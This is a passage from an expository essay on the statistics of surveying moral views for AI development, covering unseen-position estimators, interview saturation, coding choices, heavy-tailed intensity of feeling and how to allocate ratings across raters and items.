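A developer deciding whether to pay for more interviews may care more about how many new positions the next batch will add than about the total. Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, faced a similar decision after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (Raghunathan, Valiant and Zou, 2017) reports that he had caught one specimen each of 118 species, two each of 74 and three each of 44. Good and Toulmin later showed that a second expedition of the same length could be expected to find 118 − 74 + 44 − … new species, with the signs continuing to alternate.

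If the second round is *t* times as large as the first, the forecast is

*t* *f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − …

The first term is calculated as if every new interview had the same chance of producing a new position. This makes it too high, because each discovery leaves fewer positions to discover, and the later terms correct for this. Suppose that in the survey of 1,000 people, 10 positions came up three times, 6 came up four times and 4 came up five times. For another 500 interviews, *t* is 0.5 and the forecast is 30 − 5 + 1.25 − 0.38 + 0.13, or about 26 new positions. The terms shrink so quickly that positions that came up more often make almost no difference to the forecast.

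With 3,000 more interviews, *t* is 3 and the terms are 180, 180, 270, 486 and 972, with alternating signs. A single position that exactly ten people voiced would subtract 59,049 from the forecast. The formula is still right on average, but any one forecast is too erratic to be useful.

Smoothed versions of the formula multiply each term by a weight that falls towards zero as positions become more common, so common positions can't do this. Raghunathan and colleagues extend a scheme in which the weight for a position voiced *i* times is the probability that a Poisson variable is at least *i*. For 1,000 people and *t* = 3, their choice of Poisson variable gives weights of 75%, 40%, 16%, 5% and 1% to the first five terms. The position with ten voices now subtracts about 0.1 from the estimate.

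The price of smoothing is some bias. For a single population and *t* of at least 1, they prove that the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most

√((*t* + 1)/*t* × *n*^(−1/*t*))

as a share of the number of new interviews. After 1,000 interviews, that is 4.5% when *t* is 1, or 45 positions either way. When *t* is 3 it is 37%, or about 1,100 positions, which is useless to a developer who has heard only 60 positions once. The bound covers the worst possible distribution, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the developer can't count on that.

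Statisticians often summarise such results as a forecast of up to about *n* log *n* further observations, which would be 6,900 for a sample of 1,000 people. This summary omits a constant that depends on how much error is acceptable. If the error may be at most a tenth of the number of new interviews, the bound allows forecasts for about 1,300 further people after the first 1,000, and for about 180,000 after the first 80,000. A sample 80 times as large therefore extends the forecast only from 1.3 to 2.3 times the sample's size. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite a lower bound showing that no other method can do substantially better for every distribution.

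Their main contribution covers several populations at once, such as respondents in different countries. The guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of populations grows, and the same counts show where to interview next. Suppose a developer has interviewed 1,000 Americans and 200 Indians. In the combined sample, 40 positions came from only one person each, 20 from Americans and 20 from Indians. The next American then has about a 2% chance of saying something new, and the next Indian about 10%.

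### When new positions keep coming

How fast the missing mass falls depends on how it is divided among the unheard positions. In the example, the 6% might consist of 90 positions, the minimum under Chao's formula, each with a prevalence of one in 1,500. But the frequencies may instead be heavy-tailed, so that rare positions together account for a large share of the answers, and even rarer positions are more numerous still. New positions would then keep appearing however many people were consulted.

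Suppose the number of distinct positions grows as the square root of the number of people. If the first 1,000 people voice 120 positions, 4,000 people will voice 240. The missing mass is the slope of this curve, the rate at which another interview adds positions. It is 120/(2 × 1,000), or 6%, after 1,000 people and 240/(2 × 4,000), or 3%, after 4,000. Quadrupling the number of people only halves it. Reducing it to 1% takes 36,000 people, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 3.6 million.

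| People interviewed in total | New positions since the first 1,000: equally rare | New positions: square-root growth | Missing mass: equally rare | Missing mass: square-root growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 44 | 50 | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 4,000 | 78 | 120 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 259 | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 1,080 | 0% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the next 1,000 interviews are close, but by 100,000 people they differ by a factor of 12. The first 1,000 interviews would barely distinguish the two cases. Square-root growth predicts 60 positions voiced once and 15 voiced twice, but the second count could easily be 20 by chance. Chao's bound doesn't help much either. Under square-root growth, it rises from 120 unheard positions after 1,000 people to 240 after 4,000, so it grows in proportion to the number already heard instead of levelling off.

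If the number of distinct positions grows as *n*^α, one can estimate α from the data. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) shows that *f*₁ divided by the number of distinct positions heard so far converges on α as the sample grows. If 60 of 120 positions have been heard only once, the estimate is 0.5. A high share of positions heard only once is therefore a sign that more interviews will reduce the missing mass slowly.

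No large study seems to have measured α for moral positions, but *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) provides data on other subjects. It covers 28 sets of interviews, 1,147 interviews in total, in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic. The first 20 people asked about fruits named 59 kinds, and all 33 together named only 62. The list of scary things kept growing, from 153 after the first 20 people to 453 after all 99, when square-root growth would have given about 340. Answers to an open question about moral wrongs would probably grow more like the list of scary things than the list of fruits, since the possible answers have no natural limit.

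Favaro and Naulet prove that, for any sample size, no estimator of the missing mass can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution. If all 1,000 people name the same wrong, for example, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. But the true missing mass could be one in a million or one in a billion, and the survey would almost certainly have turned out the same. Any positive estimate will be a thousand times too high for some populations, and an estimate of zero will have a relative error of 100% whenever some mass is missing.

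The problem is much milder when the error of the Good–Turing estimate is measured in percentage points. Lee and Böhme, summarizing earlier work, explain that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for any distribution. That is good enough for a developer who wants to know whether the missing mass is closer to 6% or 1%, but not for one who wants to know whether 0.01% or 0.001% of answers remain unheard.

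Getting a small relative error as well requires assuming that the rare positions follow a regular pattern. The standard assumption, called regular variation, is that the number of positions with a prevalence of at least *x* grows roughly as 1/*x*^α as *x* gets smaller. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that with heavy tails of this kind, the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the true missing mass converges to one as the sample grows. But the pattern might begin only among positions with a prevalence below one in a million, and a survey of 1,000 people would then show no sign of it. For this reason, according to Favaro and Naulet, regular variation alone gives no guarantee for a sample of any given size. They add a stronger assumption about the tail, under which the Good–Turing estimate has the best achievable error rate. A developer with 1,000 interviews cannot check either assumption.

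### What saturation measures

Researchers who conduct interviews stop when they reach saturation, the point where further interviews add no new themes. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, a systematic review of 23 articles, found that studies with real data reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews. Most of these studies covered similar people and a narrow question. More varied groups require more interviews, and *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites research across several cultures that needed 20 to 40.

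These numbers are far below the ones in the tables above, mainly because the stopping rules are lenient. One rule in the same article is to do about ten interviews, then stop once three in a row add nothing new. Even if every interview had a 40% chance of adding something, three in a row would add nothing 22% of the time. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a 2026 study of student placements in Australian care homes, new codes from family carers fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth. Five interviews have a 33% chance of missing a theme that one carer in five would raise.

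Fofana, Bazeley and Regnault (2020), in *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data*, tested saturation in another way, by reanalysing interviews with 12 nurses that had yielded 67 themes. The first nine interviews predicted 51% of the variation in how often each theme came up in the last three, and they concluded that the interviews had reached saturation "at least on main themes". That is a fair conclusion for research on what most nurses experience, but one would expect to find the tails in the variation left unexplained.

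Resampling the answers to a large survey gives larger estimates of the sample size needed. In *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey*, Tran and colleagues used an earlier study in which patients answered open questions about the burden of their treatment. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the patients and recorded how often one more patient added a new theme. The chance was 32% after 30 patients, 24% after 50 and 12% after 100. A random sample of 150 patients mentioned 92% of the themes in the original study.

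The missing mass halved when the sample doubled from 50 to 100 patients, a faster drop than square-root growth implies. This is encouraging, but the method may explain part of the drop. Every subset came from the same finite list of themes, so the simulation could never produce a theme that no patient in the original study had voiced. The 92% is therefore a share of the themes already found, and the share of all themes is presumably lower.

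Weller and colleagues reached similar numbers with a looser definition of saturation, the point where the next person would add fewer than one new item on average. A survey could reach that point and still collect dozens of new items from the next hundred people. Even so, the median topic took 75 people, with a range of 15 to 194. Only five of the 28 datasets reached saturation within their own sample. For two groups of similar size that answered the same question about holidays, the estimated saturation points were 17 and 87 people.

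Weller and colleagues also estimated the total number of items in two ways. The simpler method extrapolated the falling number of new items per person. The other was capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. It estimates the total from how much people's lists overlap. If one person names 15 illnesses, another names 31, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 15 × 31 / 5, or 93. They used a more elaborate version that covers all the respondents and allows some items to be better known than others.

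| Topic | People | Items named | Total by extrapolation | Total by capture–recapture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruits | 33 | 62 | 53 | 73 |
| Fabrics | 63 | 143 | 210 | 753 |
| Qualities of a good team leader | 36 | 151 | 261 | 1,165 |
| Scary things | 99 | 453 | 662 | 1,213 |
| Things mothers do | 50 | 560 | 951 | 1,631 |

The extrapolated total for fruits is lower than the number of fruits people had already named. For team leaders, the topic closest to a moral question, the two totals differ by a factor of more than four. Neither column is accurate enough for a developer to claim to have heard, say, 80% of moral positions.

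Saturation is also misleading when each person gives only a few answers. When Weller and colleagues kept only the first three items from each list, the median saturation point fell from 75 people to 16. The shorter lists ran out of new items sooner because people tend to mention the obvious ones first. Ten people named 102 different things when they listed everything that scared them, but only 18 when their lists were cut off at three. A survey that asks each person for only one moral wrong may therefore appear complete after a few dozen people while missing rare positions, and asking "what else?" costs less than recruiting another respondent.

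Small samples capture the common ideas. Weller and colleagues looked at the items that at least a fifth of the first 20 people had mentioned. In 26 of the 28 datasets, the first ten people had named at least 95% of these items. When each person gave only three answers, the first ten named 53% of them on average.

### How coding decides the answer

All of these estimates start from a count of how many people voiced each position, so someone has to decide which answers count as the same position, a step interviewers call coding. "Killing ants is wrong" and "killing spiders is wrong" could be coded as two positions with one holder each or as one position with two holders.

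The choice greatly affects the results. Suppose a coder in the survey of 1,000 people decides that 20 of the one-off positions are really ten pairs, and merges them. Then *f*₁ falls to 40 and *f*₂ rises to 30. A stricter coder might instead split ten of the positions that two people voiced, because the two gave different reasons.

| Coding | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Missing mass | Chao's lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
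| Ten pairs merged | 40 | 30 | 4% | 27 |
| Original | 60 | 20 | 6% | 90 |
| Ten positions split | 80 | 10 | 8% | 320 |

Each change affects only 20 answers, 2% of the total, but between them they move the lower bound from 27 to 320, far more than sampling error does. The missing mass is much less sensitive to these changes, which is a good reason to prefer it when the coding is uncertain.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, shows the same effect on a much larger scale. In one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. Among other things, the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude assigned each answer to one of nine hopes. The most common was professional excellence, at 18.8%, and the rarest was creative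 expression, at 5.6%. About 1% expressed no hope.

The same arithmetic applies to hopes for AI, though they aren't moral positions. When the hopes are coded into nine categories, the rarest has about 4,500 holders, so *f*₁ and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass are both zero. By the union bound, 91 random interviews would have had at least a 95% chance of including all nine hopes, and Anthropic had already done 1,250 interviews when it first tested the tool.

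Finer codes show much smaller groups. Within "personal transformation", which accounts for 13.7% of people, 5% hoped for a romantic connection with AI. That is about 0.7% of all respondents, or some 550 people. For concerns, Anthropic allowed several per person and listed 13 main ones, down to existential risk at 6.7%. It also mentions less common concerns, such as environmental costs (4%) and geopolitics (2%). The 2% still represents about 1,600 people, and nothing Anthropic has published is nearly as rare as the rarest views the interviews could contain. A random sample of this size would have a 95% chance of including a view held by one person in 27,000.

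At the other extreme, a coder could treat every detail as significant. One respondent in Germany wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher so they had time for painting and writing poetry. Probably nobody else gave exactly that answer. If every answer is unique, *f*₁ equals *n* and the estimated missing mass is 100%, however many people take part. So the same 80,508 interviews can give any estimate from 0% to 100%, depending on how the answers are coded.

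This doesn't make the estimates arbitrary, but the developer has to decide what counts as a position before counting. A useful test is whether the difference between two answers could affect how the AI should behave. Someone who objects to killing ants because they may suffer and someone who objects because all life is sacred would both reject poisoning them. They might disagree about a painless poison, though, so a developer whose chatbot gives advice on pest control should count their views as separate positions. "Killing ants is wrong" and "killing ants is really wrong" differ only in strength, so they should count as one position.

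A classifier that must choose from a fixed list can never report a new position, and will assign an unusual answer to the closest position on the list. To estimate *f*₁, the developer needs a category for answers that don't fit, and someone to read them. In a very large study, the developer should also check answers that appear only once for mistakes. Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, warn that in large wildlife datasets the number of species with only a few detections approaches zero, which makes the estimates vulnerable to any errors among them.

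Coding is at least easy to redo. A month after the first results, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to study job displacement and productivity. A developer could likewise code its transcripts at two or three levels of detail and publish *f*₁, *f*₂ and the missing mass for each. If the missing mass is 1% with broad codes and 30% with fine ones, more interviews will mostly add variations on positions the developer has already heard.

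## Estimating how strongly people feel

Counting how many people hold each view can badly mislead a developer when some people care far more than others. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 think that poisoning ants is a serious wrong, and the other 990 find it slightly inconvenient to seal the gaps instead. Those who prefer the poison outnumber the objectors 99 to 1. But if each objector cares 200 times as much as each of the others, the objectors account for about two-thirds of the total strength of feeling.

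People who hold the same view also differ in how strongly they feel about it. One person who objects to ant poison may wince at the sight of it, while another may have left a pest control job because of it. The number of people needed to estimate the average strength of feeling depends on how large these differences are.

### When a few holders carry much of the total

In a heavy-tailed distribution of strength, a few extreme values make up a large share of the total. (This is separate from how common the positions are, which can also be heavy-tailed.) The usual model is the Pareto law, named after the economist who noticed that a fifth of Italy's population owned four-fifths of its land. If the weakest holder has a strength of 1, the share of holders with a strength above *x* is

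1 / *x*^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, one holder in eight has a strength above 4, and one in 1,000 has a strength above 100. The average is 3 and the median is 1.59.

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give a formula for how much of the total the top share *q* of people carries:

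*q*^((α − 1)/α)

With a Pareto index of 1.5, the top 1% of people who hold a view account for the cube root of 0.01, or about 22%, of the total strength of feeling. A random sample of 100 holders has a 37% chance of including nobody from this top 1%, and samples without them have an average strength of about 2.4 instead of 3. A sample that includes someone with a strength of 1,000 has an average of more than 10.

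The variance of this distribution is infinite, so the usual standard error of the average doesn't apply. For an index α between 1 and 2, the typical error of the average of *n* values instead shrinks in the long run as *n*^(1/α − 1) (Taleb, 2018, *How Much Data Do You Need?*). With an index of 1.5, the error is proportional to 1/∛*n*, so halving it takes eight times as many people instead of the usual four. The error shrinks even more slowly in small samples, and Taleb's figures for the Pareto law imply that over the first 100 people, halving it takes about 13 times as many.

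| Tail index | Share of the total carried by the top 1% | Increase in sample needed to halve the error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 46% | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 66% | 2,048 times |

The errors are also lopsided. With a tail index of 1.5, about two-thirds of large samples give an average that is too low, while some of the rest give one that is far too high. Concentration is also hard to measure directly. In Taleb and Douady's simulations with an index of 1.1, the top 1% held 66% of the total, but their measured share averaged only 41% in samples of 1,000 and 61% in samples of 100 million.

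### What a sample can still measure

The median doesn't have this problem. With an index of 1.5, a sample of 100 holders estimates the median strength, 1.59, with a margin of error of about 0.21, and a sample of 400 halves that margin, as usual. Other quantiles, such as the strength that only one holder in ten exceeds, behave the same way as long as the sample contains enough people above them.

But the median would stay the same even if the tenth of holders who feel most strongly came to care ten times as much. To measure strong feelings, a developer can instead ask holders a yes-or-no question, such as whether they would give up a job over the issue. The share who say yes is a prevalence among holders, so the earlier formulas apply. Estimating a 10% share to within a fifth of its value takes 865 holders. If only 1% of people hold the position, the developer must survey about 86,500 random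 people to find that many.

To estimate the whole tail, the developer needs the tail index. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) sets out the standard method, Hill's estimator. The developer divides each of the *k* largest values by the (*k*+1)th largest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The estimated index is one divided by that average.

Suppose the four people who feel most strongly have strengths of 100, 50, 40 and 25, and the fifth has 20. Dividing the first four by the fifth gives ratios of 5, 2.5, 2 and 1.25. Their logarithms average 0.86, so the index is 1/0.86, or 1.16. If the strongest person had been missing from the sample, the remaining three ratios would give an index of 1.64. By the formula above, the top 1% would account for 53% of the total strength in the first case and 17% in the second.

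Four values are too few to estimate the index, and even a large survey may not supply many more. The standard error is roughly α/√*k*, where *k* is the number of values used. If a developer has 1,000 holders and uses the strongest 5%, *k* is 50, and an estimate of 1.5 has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.9. The top 1% could then account for anywhere from 11% to 70% of the total. Even in Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans, if 1% held a view, the strongest 5% of them would be only 26 people.

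Using more of the sample improves the estimate only if the added values also follow the Pareto law. *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (2020) tested the method on 100,000 simulated values that all followed the law, and the estimate settled near the true index of 1.5 as *k* increased. Real data may follow the law only among the most extreme values, and including less extreme ones then biases the estimate. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) warns that a poorly chosen cut-off can leave a bias that collecting more data does not remove.

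### Whether moral feelings are heavy-tailed

None of this matters much if people's moral feelings differ only moderately in strength. The evidence on how much they differ comes mostly from money and votes, and it is fairly weak.

To measure how much something without a market price is worth to people, economists often ask them whether they would pay a given amount for it. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, did this for the red knot, a declining shorebird. They asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a protection programme that would cost their household a one-time tax. The tax varied at random from $25 to $10,000, and 23% of those shown the highest amount still voted yes.

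The average therefore depended almost entirely on the top price the researchers chose. With a top price of $200, the average household would pay at least $102, and with a top price of $10,000, at least $2,254. The median was $89 either way. Kerr, in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, similarly found that varying the assumed shape of the distribution barely affected the median but changed the average widely.

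These responses suggest a tail too heavy to be believable. Support fell only from 25% at $1,000 to 23% at $10,000. Under a Pareto law with an index of 1.5, it would have fallen to 0.8%. Only 12% of respondents had heard of the bird before the survey, and the average household gives about $4 to wildlife conservation. Parsons and Myers conclude that many people were not treating the question as a real choice about money. When they gave less weight to people who were unsure of their vote, the average dropped to $1,030, which they still considered too high.

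Some people refuse to name any price. *Protected Values* (1997) uses the term "protected values", which psychologists also call sacred values, for absolute values that people resist trading off against others, especially money. If even one in 1,000 people who hold such a value would truly refuse any sum, the average strength measured in money is infinite, and no tail index describes the distribution. It would be better to report the share who refuse separately from the distribution among everyone else.

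Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tested such refusals with real money. They had 43 people choose between pairs of statements, such as believing or not believing in God, and then offered to buy the answers. To sell one, a participant had to sign a document stating the opposite. Participants could ask for anything from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. Most responses were either $1 or a refusal, with a declining tail in between. Of the choices that people had refused to sell, 96% were the same 6 to 14 months later.

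That is good evidence that the strength of moral feeling varies a lot, but not that it follows a Pareto law. The experiment couldn't distinguish someone who would sell for $150 from someone who would never sell. It was also small, and signing a paper that says one would kill an innocent person is very different from killing one.

In surveys that use quadratic voting, respondents get a fixed budget of credits to buy votes for or against several policies, and *n* votes on one policy cost *n*² credits. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) gave 1,048 Americans 100 credits for ten policies, while another 1,095 answered on a seven-point scale. The votes were close to normally distributed. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness that is zero for a normal distribution, ranged from −0.64 to 1.33.

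But the budget limits each person to ten votes on a policy, however strongly they feel, so the votes can't have a heavy tail. Someone who would go to prison over abortion and someone who mildly dislikes it but has no opinion on the other nine policies might both spend all their credits on it. The votes show what each person cares about most, but they would look much the same whether or not a few people cared a thousand times more than the rest.

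Charitable gifts have no such limit, and *Collective Philanthropy* (2013) found that their sizes roughly follow a power law, the family that includes the Pareto law. Incomes do too, so the largest gifts may come from the richest donors rather than the most committed. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), which describes the same research, adds that the exact shape of the distribution differs between kinds of charity.

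The closest evidence from AI development is a dataset in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). Five raters stated how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, and the rescaled amounts had tails that fell off quickly. However, the rescaling removes any overall difference in how strongly the raters felt, and most of the improvements they were valuing concerned ordinary quality rather than morals. A sample of five people was also very unlikely to include a rare extreme.

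Nobody seems to have measured a tail index for how strongly people hold moral views. The refusals in Berns and colleagues' experiment make large differences in strength plausible, so a developer shouldn't rely on averages that are accurate only if those differences are small.

### How the question hides the tail

The usual questions would hide a heavy tail if there were one. Suppose strength follows the Pareto law with an index of 1.5, and the highest answer on a five-point scale covers every strength of 5 or more. About 9% of holders would choose that answer, and their true strengths would average 15. Even if everyone else could report their strength exactly, the survey would give an average of 2.1 instead of 3, which is almost a third too low. With 1,000 holders, the margin of error would be only 0.08. Surveying more people would shrink that margin but would not correct the underestimate.

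Longer scales have the same ceiling. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated their willingness to fight and die for various values on a seven-point scale. The average for sacred values was 6.61, so the scale could barely show who was more willing than others.

The numbers on a scale also give only the order of the answers. The distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be larger than the distance from "neutral" to "agree", so treating the steps as equal is an assumption. *Hidden Distances* (2026) examined a Danish website that matches voters with candidates and found that the assumed spacing between answers affects which candidates it recommends.

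A single choice between two answers records no strength at all. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections, one to a spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the data would look the same. They prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the system its developer would most prefer, because the choices don't show which improvements matter more. (What can be learned when people make many choices is a question for the next section.)

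*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more optimistic result, showing that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training examples come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs. The two results are compatible, since a method can do well on average without always finding the best system. But a model that is useful on average may still serve a small group poorly.

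Recording roughly how strongly people feel takes little extra effort. Whitfill and Slocum's raters reported that naming an amount took only 6 to 10% longer. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that many preference datasets already let people mark a preference as strong or weak, which is easier than giving a number. These marks show the share of people above one level of strength. Adding a few higher levels, such as "I would stop using the product over this", would show much more of the tail.

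### Comparing strengths between people

A more basic objection to adding up strengths of feeling is that they may not be comparable between people. If all of one person's feelings were a thousand times as intense as another's, the two might still make the same choices, because each person weighs their feelings only against their own other feelings. An apparent heavy tail could then mean only that a few people use bigger numbers.

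One way to compare how strongly people feel is to put everyone on the same scale, by giving them equal budgets or, as Whitfill and Slocum do, dividing by each person's own spread. This may be a fair way to share influence, but it assumes, without testing, that people feel equally strongly overall. Counting heads makes an even stronger assumption, that everyone who holds a position feels equally strongly about it, so a developer can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare intensities.

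Looking at what people do is a better way to gauge how strongly they feel. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a rating scale, a rating scale plus a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents could then pledge part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to campaign groups on guns or immigration. Some could later write to their senators about abortion or the minimum wage.

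All three methods predicted these actions to some extent. Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than the plain scale did, and in the later tasks the relationship was at least twice as strong, though less certain because the sample was smaller. The importance question helped less consistently. Cavaillé and colleagues caution that two people who each buy three votes may not care equally. Their test shows that reported strength helps predict behaviour, but it does not show that one person's strength can be added to another's.

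Money is a poor common measure of how strongly people feel, because $100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Asking people to put a price on their moral views would presumably also make some of those with the strongest feelings abandon the survey. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people responded with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values.

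### When people exaggerate

If strong feelings earn more influence, people have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose 1,000 people have an average strength of 3, and one of them claims a strength of 3,000. This roughly doubles the average but hardly changes the median. Even without such an incentive, people claim more strong opinions when nothing limits how many they can claim. In Quarfoot and colleagues' study, some people used both a rating scale and a voting budget. On the rating scale, 13% of them chose the strongest answer on at least eight of ten policies. With the budget, only 7% cast three or more votes on that many policies.

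The quadratic price is meant to make people vote in proportion to how strongly they feel. Each additional vote costs about two credits more than the last, so someone who cares twice as much about an issue should buy about twice as many votes. If every vote cost the same, people would do best to spend all their credits on their favourite issue. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites a proof that only the quadratic price makes the votes add up to what the population wants, provided that everyone agrees on how likely one more vote is to change the outcome. But when credits are free and worthless outside the survey, the votes show at most each person's priorities among the issues.

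Berns and colleagues used real stakes instead. Each participant named a price, and then a roll of two dice set the amount offered. The participant sold only if the roll was higher than the price. Since the dice set the payment, overstating the price could not raise it and could only prevent a sale the participant wanted.

Limiting everyone's influence doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer 2023) analyses a method that scales people's moral preferences to equal size and then averages them. If everyone is honest, a minority of 30% gets its way in less than 30% of decisions, and in almost none if it disagrees with the majority about nearly everything. If both groups misreport, a large enough majority can sometimes cancel out the minority completely. Picking one person at random and following their preferences removes any reason to lie, and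 *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of such a rule. But random selection ignores how strongly anyone feels, and Feffer notes that people may dislike having a stranger decide for them.

A cap on reported strength that prevents a liar from claiming 3,000 also prevents an ascetic who really feels that strongly from reporting it. The developer can avoid part of this dilemma by using reported strength to decide which positions to investigate, rather than to weight votes. It can then ask people who hold those positions what they have already given up for them. Many Jains, for example, give up root vegetables. A daily restriction like that doesn't require wealth, and it is easier to check than a self-reported 10 out of 10.

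## Dividing the effort between people, questions and answers

A developer that can pay for 10,000 answers could ask 10,000 people one question each, or 100 people 100 questions each. It could also spread the answers over thousands of items, such as pairs of chatbot responses, or have many people judge the same few items.

The size of the rater pool determines which positions can turn up. A random pool of 50 people has a 61% chance of containing nobody who holds a 1% position, and asking those 50 people more questions won't change that. A pool of 1,000 will almost certainly contain several holders, but each item usually goes to only a few members. The sample size in the detection formula for a single item is therefore *K*, the number of raters who judge that item. With five random raters, the chance that at least one is a holder is 5% for a 1% position and 41% for a 10% position, whether the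 pool has 1,000 people or a million.

| Raters per item | Items covered by 10,000 answers | Chance that a 1% position has a holder on an item | Same for a 10% position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 500 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 33 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Every row includes about 100 answers from holders of the 1% position, but most of those answers will concern items on which the position makes no difference. Suppose 20 of 2,000 items are about killing insects, and five raters judge each one. If every item goes to different people, 100 people judge the insect items, and there is a 63% chance that at least one holds the position. If the same five people judge all 20 items, the chance is 5%. Asking everyone in a pool of 1,000 directly whether they hold the position would take only 1,000 answers and find about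 ten holders.

### Raters per item when comparing two models

Most studies of how to divide a fixed number of ratings have a different purpose, which is to find out which of two AI models gives answers closer to those of human raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated different ways of dividing the ratings for five sets of human ratings, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (the DICES dataset), offensive language across 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about tweets on jobs.

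For each dataset, the researchers estimated how divided the raters tended to be and generated artificial items with similar divisions. They then drew *K* human answers per item, *K* answers from a model that matched the humans perfectly, and *K* from a model with some random noise added. After repeating this 1,000 times, they checked whether a statistical test could detect that the perfect model was better.

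The results depended heavily on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares only the most common answer on each item, while total variation compares the shares of people who gave each answer. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that was enough when noise made up 30% of the worse model's answers, along with the best number of raters per item.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
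| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Accuracy usually worked best with one or two raters per item, because with many answers the noise averages out and the worse model's most common answer is usually right too. Measures that use the whole distribution of answers generally benefited from more raters, which is a good argument against the common practice of collecting three to five ratings per item and keeping only the majority answer.

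The totals cover few items when divided by the number of raters per item. A thousand ratings with 120 raters per item cover eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 raters cover a single tweet. One tweet was enough because the simulated tweets were nearly identical. In the distribution fitted to that question, the most common answer had a share of about 27% on every item, usually within half a percentage point. A real test of a chatbot needs many more than eight items, since a chatbot can do well on questions about insects and badly on questions about euthanasia. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect new data to check their results.

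These numbers also provide little information about rare views. With 120 raters, at least one would hold a given 1% position on 70% of items, but a model that ignored the position completely would be off by only 0.02 in total variation (which they calculate by adding up the errors in all the shares). On an evenly split question, luck in the choice of 120 raters typically produces a difference of about 0.07. So a test can reliably identify the better of two models even if both ignore every rare position.

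The 2025 simulation also treated each rating as if it came from a new person. But the same people rate many items, and someone who is strict about one conversation tends to be strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real ratings from DICES. All 123 raters in DICES judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could draw whole people, each with all of their answers, instead of drawing raters separately for every conversation. This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 when they scored models by average error in the shares. They tested nothing above 100, so the true best number may be higher.

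The toxic comments came in batches of 20, and the same raters judged every comment in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the best number on this measure from 9 to 20. The total number of ratings needed rose two- to fivefold, depending on the measure.

A standard formula shows why repeated answers from the same people are worth less. If the correlation between any two of a person's answers is *ρ*, then *m* answers from that person are worth about as much as

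*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

answers from different people. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 answers are worth about seven. For a firm moral position the correlation is close to 1, so 20 questions about it give hardly more information about its prevalence than one.

### Small groups within the pool

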